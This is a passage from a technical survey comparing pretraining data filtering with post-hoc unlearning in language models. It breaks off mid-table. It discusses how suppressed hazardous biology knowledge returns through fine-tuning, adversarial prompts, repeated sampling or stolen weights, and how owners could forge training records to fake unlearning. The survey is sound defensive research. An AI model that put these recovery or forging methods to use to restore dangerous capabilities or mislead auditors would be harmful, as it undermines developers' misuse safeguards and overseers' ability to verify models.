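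The models trained with gradient ascent had learned to avoid medical text, in a way that was slow to reverse, rather than only losing their medical knowledge. The filter took out 99% of medical documents, so the filtered model is close to one never trained on medical text. A model that had only lost its medical knowledge should relearn it about as fast as the filtered model, but the model trained with gradient ascent took up to 20 times as long. The loss increase of 11.10 also means that a typical token of PubMed text became about 66,000 times less likely, compared with about 1.3 times for filtering alone.

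For a developer who wants to prevent misuse, this resistance could be at least as useful as a lack of knowledge, but it may depend on how the attacker trains. Glarou and Jaggi tuned the attacker's learning rate for each model, which is a stronger test than a single fixed rate, but they report no attack that rescaled the weights.

### Why the token budgets differ so much

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted attack for 305 million tokens, while the largest filtered model in *DETER* resisted for 0.10 million. Both attacks used a similar number of tokens per step, so the models resisted for 10,000 steps and two or three steps, respectively.

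Most of the difference probably comes from how each paper judged that the filtered model had caught up with the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions about biothreats as well. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict PubMed text as well, and a model can improve at that by picking up the vocabulary and style of research papers, without learning medicine, which would take more than three steps. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model caught up on PubMed text without getting any better at medical questions. Its loss on those questions was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the attack and 1.54 above it when the PubMed loss had caught up.

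The unfiltered models that the attacks had to match were also very different. The one in *DETER* had about 1 billion parameters and was trained on about 21 billion tokens, so it probably contained far less knowledge than a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Its lead over the filtered model on PubMed text was only 0.21, and an attacker can close a small gap quickly. The subject also matters, because ordinary web pages contain a lot of everyday medicine that helps a model with PubMed text, but few contain the specialised virology in WMDP.

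A third experiment shows how much these choices matter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia with and without its biology articles. The filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology articles. This experiment also tested text prediction on a small model, but matching the loss took hundreds of times as much training as in *DETER*. The unfiltered model had seen only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker had to supply more than 60% of that amount. Here the filtered models already knew Wikipedia's style but lacked the subject matter.

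| Experiment | Finishing line | Tokens after filtering | Tokens after a post-hoc method |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9B | Unfiltered model's score on biothreat questions | More than 305 million | Over ten times fewer (circuit breaking) |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254M | Unfiltered model's loss on Wikipedia biology | 85 to 92 million | 13 million (RMU) |
| *DETER*, 1.03B | Unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text | 0.10 million | 0.15 million (RMU on the filtered model) |

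The ratios within each experiment are more useful than the absolute budgets. In the first two experiments, where the post-hoc method had real knowledge to remove, the model treated with it relearned much faster than a filtered model.

*DETER*'s ratio of 20 also depends on the endpoint chosen. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 16 million tokens, the model with gradient ascent still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone. But by then it did no worse than a model whose training data they had filtered by removing individual medical tokens.

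### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A web page about farming may contain two sentences about a disease. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole page, but a token filter can hide just those two sentences. Rathi and Radford tried token filtering on medical content, with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

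To match the medical loss of the 1.8-billion-parameter model with placeholders, an ordinary model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation that the filtered model used. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. For the same effect on medicine, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering.

Rathi and Radford used the internal features of an existing language model to label medical tokens in a sample of documents, then trained a smaller classifier on those labels and ran it over the whole corpus. Random errors in the labels quickly made filtering less effective. A stricter threshold partly made up for a poor classifier, though it lowered the model's performance on everything else.

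They also tested the common worry that a model must know about a dangerous subject to recognise it and refuse to discuss it. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the one with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

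### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which can still work when some of that text is missed. Much as in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment on entangled knowledge, text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject can update only a few reserved weights during training. The developer then sets those weights to zero.

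Text that the labelling missed can update any weight, but it mostly changes the reserved ones, because they already handle the subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 1 million tokens of it. The share that leaked into the rest of the network fell as models grew, at least between 8 and 64 million parameters.

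In the Wikipedia experiment, the attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the deleted biology knowledge, the same number as after strict filtering, which had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The deletion approach needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

Setting a few weights to zero in the finished network made biology about as hard to relearn as if the network had never read about it, so the fact that training is over does not by itself rule out removal. But this worked only because training had kept the knowledge in a known place. That supports the pessimists' view that unlearning is hard because of how ordinary pretraining spreads knowledge through a network, and it suggests that a method applied after ordinary pretraining would have to find or create a similar separation.

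### What filtering costs and misses

Filtering takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running the full two-stage filter took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. The filtering run took a larger share of machine time, about 2,900 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 80 GPUs) compared with about 15,600 for one training run. That share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, since the filter has to read the text only once.

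The bigger drawback is that filtering also removes harmless text. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. On real web text, that second figure was probably much lower. When O'Brien and colleagues had the classifier remove only documents it scored as more likely than not to be unwanted, it removed 0.94% of the first-phase documents, while the blocklist removed 8.4%. If the classifier was roughly right, about nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed were harmless. General test scores hardly changed, but such tests could easily miss a loss of specialised biology knowledge.

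A filter that removes less text will miss more of the material it is meant to catch. In Shilov and colleagues' bilingual experiment, a small share of unfiltered Spanish taught the model a good deal. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so the same error rate could matter more in a commercial model, but the trend so far has been in the other direction. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters when viral proteins were removed from the training data.

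But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. It might also work out missing facts from general biology, which no filter can remove without making the model much less useful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but adds that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

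Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on text without toxic and harmful content. Compared with its unfiltered counterpart, the model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it complied more easily when the prompt included examples of compliance. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, while a willingness to comply can emerge from almost any text. RepSelect had a similar weakness, so switching from unlearning to filtering may not help with tendencies.

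Finally, filtering cannot remove what a model has already learned. Someone may ask a developer to delete their personal details, or a field of research may turn out to be dangerous years after a model was trained on it. Filtering out that material then requires a new training run, which took about five days on 128 GPUs for O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small model. It is easier to restore filtered material, which Rathi and Radford found a developer could train back into a model fairly efficiently.

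### Whether the case for filtering depends on the dispute

People who favour filtering often argue that because unlearning after training only suppresses knowledge, developers of open-weight models should keep that knowledge out of the training data.

A developer about to train an open-weight model has reason to filter its data even if unlearning can in principle remove knowledge. No post-hoc method that uses little compute has yet matched a filtered model in a direct test on knowledge learned in pretraining, though the newest methods haven't been tested this way. Filtering has withstood longer attacks and takes little compute, so I think it is the better choice for hazards the developer can identify in advance.

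If a post-hoc method worked as well as filtering, the developer could label a few thousand documents instead of sorting hundreds of millions, keep the harmless text that a broad filter discards, and adjust the result without repeating pretraining. UNDO could offer the same advantages if it turned out to need far less computation than retraining.

Filtering would still have two advantages. The developer would never hold weights that contained the knowledge, so nobody could steal or leak them. Confidence in the model would also rest partly on a record of its training data, rather than mainly on failed attacks, as it does with unlearning. This second advantage depends on the filter's accuracy, because the record provides little assurance if the classifier missed relevant documents.

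Unlearning would also be useful if the opposite result held. Suppression would still complement filtering when a prompt supplies information that was filtered out of the training data, as long as nobody fine-tunes the model. Many developers also could not afford to retrain for every deletion request.

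## What can be verified from the final weights

When a developer releases an unlearned model, a regulator may want to know whether certain data influenced the weights, which is the usual concern in privacy law, or whether the weights still hold some capability, which matters more for misuse. Either can be true without the other. Retraining a model without one virology paper removes that paper's influence, but the model may still learn the same facts from other papers. A document can also shift many weights slightly without leaving anything that an attacker could recover.

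### Why the weights cannot show which data produced them

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can prove from the final weights alone that a model has unlearned a data point. They attack a common definition, under which a model has unlearned the point if training without it could have produced the same weights, or nearly the same. Their argument runs:

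1. Each training step depends on a batch of examples only through the batch's average gradient.
2. Different batches can have the same average gradient, or almost the same.
3. An owner who trained on the point can therefore take the record of that training and replace every batch that contains the point with one that does not.
4. The altered record describes training on permitted data that ends at the same weights.
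5. By the definition, those weights are both unlearned and not unlearned, and the owner can comply without changing the model.

Thudi and colleagues call this replacement "forging". A linear model with two weights shows how it works. Both weights start at zero, so every prediction is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, an example's gradient is the prediction minus the correct answer, multiplied by the input.

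| Batch | Input | Answer | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | (−2, 0) |
| A | (1, 2) | 2 | (−2, −4) |
| B | (1, 0) | 4 | (−4, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | 4 | (0, −4) |

Both batches have an average gradient of (−2, −2), so a step of size 0.1 takes the weights to (0.2, 0.2). An owner who trained on batch A and must unlearn the second example in A could claim to have used batch B, and a verifier who recomputed the step would find nothing wrong.

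A full training record is therefore not proof of unlearning either. Researchers had proposed such records, which contain saved weights and the batches used between them, as a way to show that someone had trained a model. A thief who has only the final weights would find it hard to invent a plausible record, but the model's owner already has a true one and needs to alter only the steps that used the unwanted point.

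Verifiers must also accept small discrepancies, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Thudi and colleagues tested how small a forger could make these discrepancies, using a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about 0.000001. The distance stayed below 0.0001 even when they used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Large batches help the forger because averages over many examples vary little.

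### How hard forging is

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) calculate how much of the space of possible data could replace a given example. In the two-weight model, a replacement for the second example in batch A needs a gradient of exactly (−2, −4). Its input must therefore lie on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), which has zero area in the plane. The input (2, 4) with the answer 1 is one such replacement. If the model also has a constant term, no other example can replace the original.

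For a broad class of smooth loss functions, they prove that the volume of acceptable replacements is at most proportional to

$$\tau^{(d-r)/2}.$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is how far the replacement's gradient may be from the original's, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data, and at most $r$ directions in the data space have little effect on the gradient. With $d=10$ and $r=2$, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. The same scaling holds for batches. Dixit and colleagues also show that data drawn at random from an ordinary distribution are very unlikely to work as replacements, so a forger would need unusual data, which an auditor might notice.

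Experiments in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) also suggest that auditors can catch forgers. Existing forging methods left discrepancies orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating the same calculation. Forged records had passed because earlier work set a generous tolerance to avoid rejecting honest owners.

These findings make forging less of a practical threat, but they do not refute the original argument. A forger can still deliberately construct a suitable replacement, even if random sampling would almost never find one. The volume bound also contains a constant that can grow quickly with the number of dimensions, so for a large model it may rule out very little unless the tolerance is tiny. If the training data include two copies of a document, an owner can replace one with the other without using any unusual data.

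A strict tolerance helps only a verifier who has the training record. Someone with only the final weights has no steps to recompute, so the owner does not need to forge anything.

### Definitions based on the procedure

An honest training record and a forged one can end at the same weights, even though the owner did different things. Thudi and colleagues therefore want to define unlearning by the procedure and have an auditor check that the owner followed it. If unlearning means retraining without the data point, a forger's claim to have unlearned it is false whatever the weights are. Some procedures reduce the computation that retraining takes. One of them, SISA, splits the data into parts and trains a separate network on each, so the owner has to retrain only the network that used the point.

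Thudi and colleagues point out that an owner could choose forged batches and then perform every calculation on them correctly. An audit must therefore restrict where the data come from as well as check the arithmetic. If the auditor set a random order for the remaining data, for example, the owner could no longer pick convenient batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove a claim without revealing the private data behind it. The system includes defences against two published forging methods.

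Certified unlearning is another definition of this kind. It compares the range of models that a random unlearning procedure might produce with the range that a reference procedure might produce without the forgotten data. For every set $S$ of possible models, it requires

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model}\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{reference model}\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same with the two models swapped. If $\delta=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, no outcome is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. At $\varepsilon=10$ the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees very little. Since the definition concerns probabilities, a single set of weights cannot meet it or fail it.

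An auditor who can rerun the procedure can test such a claim, as Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) do in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. In each run, they train a model on a random half of a set of candidate examples, then unlearn that half. They then try to tell from the unlearned model which of the candidates were used in training. If they guess much better than chance, traces remain, and they convert their success into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence.

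On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on retained data, and 81.5 for the fine-tuning alone. It was 142.5 for a method whose guarantee assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. All three methods clearly failed, but on a small model trained on Shakespeare's text, the bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17.

A low bound is hard to interpret because the audit may be weak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also got bounds of about zero for a certified method at settings where its guarantee was as loose as $\varepsilon=100{,}000$. So the audit can refute a claim of unlearning but cannot confirm one. It also took 60 rounds of training and unlearning for each uncertified method, which would take too much computation for a large language model.

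Comparing the model before and after unlearning takes much less computation. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, compare hidden representations rather than outputs, because a provider can fake the outputs without changing the representations. Their verifier accepts an unlearning claim if the representations of forgotten examples changed more than those of similar retained examples on at least two of four measures. In tests on image classifiers, it was right for 98.9% of claims about whole classes and 94.9% of claims about individual images.

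However, this shows only that the representations changed. RMU might well pass a similar test even though it mostly suppresses knowledge. The same problem affects *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), which finds that none of eleven existing methods combines good forgetting, retained ability and privacy with a clear audit signal. Its method trains the model so that forgotten and retained text become easier to tell apart when an auditor compares the old and new models. This deliberate difference is good evidence that the developer ran the procedure, but the knowledge could still be in the weights.

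### Probes and restoration tests

Checking for a capability does not require knowing how the model got it. If the held-out recovery test recovers the knowledge, that is strong evidence that unlearning only suppressed it. Tests that read or alter a model's activations are faster, but a positive result from them is weaker evidence of suppression.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used probes on image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes. They also probed oracles, which are models retrained from scratch without those classes. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. The last column is for a method that unlearns by training on random labels. The oracles' own outputs were never correct on these classes, and the unlearned models' outputs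 were correct at most 1% of the time.

| Classes forgotten | Original model | Retrained without them | Unlearned with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75.0% | 85.2% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.9% | 60.9% | 72.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1% | 30.4% | 57.8% |

The probe did well even on models that had never seen the forgotten classes, and in one case it did better than on the original model. The tester trains the probe on labelled images of those classes, so the probe can learn to recognise them using what the network learned about shapes and textures from other images. High probe accuracy therefore does not show that unlearning failed.

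The difference from the retrained model is more informative. The unlearned model scored 15 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 27 points higher on Tiny-ImageNet, which suggests that some knowledge of the classes remained. Gao and colleagues also found that unlearning could reduce accuracy on a forgotten class to zero by changing only the final layer, which leaves all earlier features intact.

They propose a way to make unlearning affect those features by tying each class's weights in the final layer to the average features of its images. Combined with one existing method, it lowered the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%. They count a score below the retrained model's as an improvement. But a model that had only lost the class should resemble the retrained one, so such a low score suggests that the method also damaged general features or taught the network to treat those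 images differently.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore the model's recognition of the forgotten class instead of detecting the class with a new classifier. They found features specific to the class using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then shifted those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original, by ten times the difference, and ran the remaining layers. If the model recognised the class again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed it.

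Most of the 12 methods failed this test, including retraining. A model retrained without birds never recognised a bird, but after restoration at the ninth layer it recognised 99.6% of them. There are two problems with taking this as evidence of suppression:

- The retraining started from a network already pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large image collection, and left out birds only in the later training. The retrained model is therefore not an oracle. Jang and colleagues themselves attribute the result to features inherited from pretraining.
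- The test copies information from the original model, so the answer may come from the copied features, as in Hong and colleagues' patching experiments.

The test may also miss knowledge that remains in the model. The one method that stayed at 0% throughout resets some layers to new starting values. If those layers come after the point where the tester restores the features, the result may be 0% only because the reset layers can't use those features, and the earlier layers could still contain information about the class.

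False positives of the kind Gao and colleagues found should be less common for isolated facts. A probe can use general visual features to recognise birds, but information about other people doesn't help it work out one person's birth year. A tester can train the probe on some people and test it on others, much as Deeb and Roger did with fine-tuning. Subjects like virology are closer to the image classes, because a model's knowledge of ordinary biology already includes much of what a probe or an attacker needs.

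### Detecting suppressed knowledge from activation geometry

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) look for suppressed knowledge without an attack, a trained probe or a copy of the original model. They replace the identifying names in questions about a concept, such as Harry Potter, with neutral ones. They then subtract the hidden state for each anonymized question from the hidden state for the original, which should remove the effect of the wording and leave what the model associates with the concept. They hypothesize that these differences point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and scatter if it does not.

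To measure the scatter, they divide the questions into ten groups, average the differences within each group, and compare the ten resulting directions. One of their scores runs from 0, when all the directions agree, to 2. Across ten language models, this score was on average 1.2 higher for the invented authors in TOFU than for Harry Potter, and it was higher in every model. Some of TOFU's scatter may reflect the variety of its questions, which are about separate people, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world.

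The results after unlearning are much weaker. Peleg and colleagues applied five methods to three models and three concepts, then tried to recover the knowledge:

| Attack | Rank correlation between scatter and recovery |
|---|---|
| Supplying context in the prompt | −0.51 |
| Adding adversarial text to the prompt | +0.45 |
| Steering the hidden states | +0.48 |

Each row uses whichever direct measure of scatter gave the strongest result, so the measures differ between rows. More scatter went with less recovery in the first attack but with more recovery in the other two. Peleg and colleagues suggest that prompting with context needs one coherent direction while the other attacks can exploit many, but they have not tested this. Until someone explains the difference, a high scatter score after unlearning could be a good or bad sign, depending on the attack.

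The measure did detect one clear case, in which gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and those it was meant to forget to zero, while the scatter hardly changed. This is a useful warning sign, but none of the attacks fine-tuned the model, so the study does not show whether the measure predicts relearning.

It also had no language model that had never read about the concept. Peleg and colleagues say training one would take too many resources, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come close for biothreat knowledge. Measuring the scatter in the filtered and unfiltered versions would show whether the score detects missing knowledge on identical questions. Applying RMU to the unfiltered version would then show whether the score distinguishes suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge.

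### Exposing suppression and certifying removal

A single successful attack can show that knowledge was only suppressed, provided the attack did not supply that knowledge itself. Failed attacks cannot prove that the knowledge was removed, however many there are. Publishing a test can make it less reliable, because a developer can then train the model to pass it, as PARS does with its decoders.

A stricter definition of removal does not help a tester who has only the final weights. Deeb and Roger require that the weights share no information with the forgotten answer. Like certified unlearning, this requirement applies to a procedure and the range of results it could have produced, so a tester cannot check it from one set of weights. The proofs for linear models avoid this problem by showing that unlearning produces exactly the oracle's weights, but nobody has such a proof for a large language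 model.

A method could remove knowledge completely even if its developer couldn't prove it from the weights, so these limits on verification don't support the view that unlearning can only suppress knowledge. Forging undermines claims of retraining from scratch just as much, and everyone agrees that retraining removes the influence of the data left out. The same limitation applies to models trained on filtered data, and outsiders can trust a developer's record of the training data only as far as they can audit it.

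The view that better methods can remove knowledge gets no support either, because a model that passes every current test may still contain that knowledge. Even without certification, if an unlearned model relearned at the same pace as an oracle under many different attacks, that would be strong evidence against the starting-weights claim. A later attack that distinguished the two models could still overturn that conclusion.

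## What suppression is worth when the weights stay private

The attacks that most reliably undo unlearning change the weights, which most users of a closed-weight model cannot do. Suppression could therefore be good enough for such a model even if no method truly removes the knowledge. That depends on what users can do through the service and how likely the weights are to leak.

### Ordinary prompts

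If a model that has lost a fact and a model that suppresses it give the same answers to plain questions, a user who asks only such questions cannot tell them apart. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that changing the outputs can be enough when users can access the model only through a service. They assume that users are curious but honest and do not try to trick the model.

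Even honest users can stumble on a suppressed answer. Most benchmarks make the model pick its likeliest token every time, while services usually pick tokens partly at random. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, drew 200 answers to each question from unlearned models and estimated how revealing the worst of $k$ answers would be. If each answer has a chance $q$ of being right, at least one of $k$ is right with probability

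$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If each answer independently has a $q=1\%$ chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak reaches 72% at $k=128$ answers, which a busy service could easily produce. On TOFU and a set of news articles, leakage rose sharply with $k$ for almost every unlearning method.

Some of this leakage would happen after true removal too, so it is evidence of hidden knowledge only if it exceeds the leakage from a model retrained without the data. One question was which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The unlearned models gave the right answer, 669, at least once in 64 tries, but so did a model retrained without the article. The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options finds the right answer within eight tries 90% of the time.

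The provider also controls how the service samples. A common setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set $p$ to 0.2 on TOFU, leakage stayed nearly constant as the number of sampled answers grew. They also developed an unlearning procedure that samples the model, adds any leaked answers to the forget set and unlearns again. It brought leakage on TOFU close to zero at 128 answers. Against users who can't access the weights, both measures can work without removing the knowledge from the model.

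Ordinary users may notice the damage to nearby knowledge. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) had a language model write 100 safe questions on subjects close to WMDP's biology. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only one point but reduced its accuracy on the safe questions from 98% to 47%. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* describes a different side effect, in which a model unlearned with another method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), answered requests for simple C programs with irrelevant text.

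### Determined prompting

A more determined user rewords requests, builds up to them over several messages or fills the prompt with related material. Diamant and colleagues tried two automated attacks of this kind, which need only access to the service. They also tried one that needs the weights because it uses the model's gradients to search for effective text. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology questions, and the prompt-only column shows the result of the more effective of the first two attacks.

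| Model and method | Direct question | Prompt-only attack | Attack using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (originally 69.1%) | | | |
| RMU | 25.0% | 25.7% | 28.1% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 25.9% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 25.3% | 54.2% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% |
| Zephyr-7B (originally 65.9%) | | | |
| RMU | 31.7% | 30.9% | 36.4% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 49.3% |
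| NPO | 25.3% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 29.6% | 47.4% |

ELM trains a model to write about a topic as a novice would, and OrthoGrad removes the part of the forgetting gradient that conflicts with retained text. In nine of the ten cases, the prompt-only attacks raised accuracy by less than two points or lowered it. The attack using the weights often recovered most of what unlearning had hidden. Llama unlearned with RMU withstood this attack, but its MMLU score had also fallen from 60% to 40%, so some of its resistance may come from general damage to the model.

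The exception is ELM on Zephyr. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 26.6% to 55.8% just from starting the prompt with school and college biology questions and their answers.

Long biology prompts seem to have left the models unlearned by methods other than ELM unable to answer at all, which may be why those methods withstood prompting. With a few safe biology questions and answers in the prompt, every one of these models scored exactly 25% on the safe questions, which is what a model would score by choosing the same letter every time. The original models scored 99% or 100%. The same failure that stops an attacker would also stop a student who pastes in a page of lecture notes.

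Two other results suggest that the prompt-only column understates the risk. Shah and colleagues recovered about 16 points of recall on Harry Potter by giving the user some authority in the prompt, so prompting can work against methods that withstood it here. The attack that uses the weights also produces text, and Diamant and colleagues note that earlier work found similar text that worked on several models. An attacker could therefore find such text using an open-weight model and then send it to a private one.

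Removal would help against prompts that recover suppressed knowledge, though a model without the knowledge could still use whatever the prompt supplied. The provider of a closed-weight model can also watch for suspicious conversations and, when it discovers a successful attack, change the model for everyone.

### Customer fine-tuning

Some services train a private copy of the model on a customer's data. This lets the customer change the weights without receiving them, and in this case the difference between suppression and removal matters a lot.

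If unlearning had removed a model's knowledge of virology, a customer could restore it only by uploading virology text for fine-tuning, and the provider could screen for that. Suppressed knowledge can return after fine-tuning on text that such a screen would not flag. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that 200 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text brought models unlearned with RMU and ELM back to their original WMDP biology scores.

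The provider does have one advantage over the customer, which is that it makes the last change before the model goes into service. It can keep the weight changes that unlearning made and add them again after the customer's training:

$$\theta_{\text{served}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{original}})$$

This takes one addition per weight and no further training. In the same experiments, it restored part of the suppression, even in models fine-tuned on the forget set. The update from K-FADE, the paper's own method, worked better than the updates from RMU or ELM.

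A little algebra shows what can go wrong. Write $u$ for the unlearning update, and suppose that the customer's training starts from the unlearned model, reverses a fraction $f$ of $u$ and adds a useful change $c$. Adding $u$ again gives

$$\theta_{\text{served}}=\theta_{\text{original}}+(2-f)\,u+c.$$

If fine-tuning reversed the whole update, $f=1$ and reapplying it leaves the model with $u$. If fine-tuning reversed only a tenth, the model ends up with $1.9u$, which may bring extra side effects. The provider could avoid this by training the customer's copy from the original weights and adding $u$ once at the end. The algebra also assumes that fine-tuning brings the knowledge back by reversing $u$. If it changes the weights in some other way, the old update may no longer block the knowledge, which could be why reapplication restored only part of the suppression.

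Reapplying an update is therefore useful maintenance, but the provider still has to test each customer's model afterwards for both the unwanted knowledge and the skill the customer paid for. If unlearning actually removed the knowledge, the provider could test less often.

### Harmless later updates

Developers also retrain their own models, to make their responses more polite or teach them a new format. The Wikipedia result suggests that this retraining can undo suppression even when nobody is trying to recover the knowledge.

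The clearest warning comes from Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They drop the forget set and specify only what the model should keep, such as answering medical questions. The model generates text of its own, and training makes it as uncertain as possible about that text while teaching it the material to keep:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

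The first term is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all tokens. The system then checks each prediction and returns a fixed refusal if the probabilities are close to even.

In the medical version, disguised harmful requests succeeded at most 0.3% of the time across four models. But the models became useless for nearly everything outside medicine. The largest model's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 71% to 0.4%, while its average on medical multiple-choice tests fell only from 51% to 48%.

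Then Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models on 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the attack success rate rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method had suppressed the harmful abilities instead of erasing them, and recommend it only for models that nobody will fine-tune again. A hospital could use such a model as it is, but a developer that ships an update every month would have to repeat the unlearning each time.

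*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that most unlearning methods don't account for what happens to the model later. It adds a penalty during unlearning that is meant to keep unrelated fine-tuning from reviving the knowledge. Even if the penalty works, it doesn't cover fine-tuning related to the forgotten subject.

Unlearning has to be repeated when the suppression wears off, but a developer that tests the model after every update can do this before users see the new version. The danger is that a developer will think the knowledge is gone and stop testing.

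### Theft of the weights

The difference between suppression and removal matters most when someone steals the weights. The provider can't monitor conversations with the stolen copy, choose its sampling settings or reapply an update to it, and nobody can recall it. The thief can fine-tune it for as long as they like, so suppression delays them only by the time relearning takes, which for most methods is a few hundred steps or fewer.

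An invented example shows how much depends on the chance of release. Suppose that suppression blocks 95% of misuse through the service but only 5% once the weights are out, and that people would attempt the same amount of misuse either way. If $p$ is the chance that the weights get out, the share of misuse that remains is

$$R(p)=0.05\,(1-p)+0.95\,p=0.05+0.90\,p.$$

| Chance of release (invented) | Misuse through the service | Misuse of released weights | Total remaining |
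|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Removal that blocked 95% in both settings would leave 5% whatever the chance of release, $p$. It would be only 1.8 points better than suppression if $p$ was 2%, but 90 points better if release was certain. On these numbers, a developer with good security might reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

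The conclusion depends on the assumption that people would attempt as much misuse with stolen weights as with private ones. Nobody can monitor the use of stolen weights or ban the user's account, so attempts might well increase. If they rose tenfold, a 2% chance of release would leave 23.9% of the original amount of misuse instead of 6.8%, and four fifths of it would come from the stolen copy. A developer that intends to publish the weights in a year or two should use a $p$ close to 1, however good its security is today.

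Removing knowledge from the served model is not enough if the developer keeps copies of the original weights, because a thief might take those instead. An update $u$ kept for reapplication needs the same protection as the original model, since anyone who has both $u$ and the unlearned model can subtract $u$ from the unlearned weights and recover the original exactly.

### Refusal training and filters

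If suppression is enough for a private model, developers have alternatives to unlearning. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, or leave it unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs.

Sasaki and colleagues compared refusal training with ordinary unlearning, done here by gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples. Every trained model in the table also learned medical instructions. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests succeeded.

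| Model | Original | Medical training only | With refusal training | With ordinary unlearning | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
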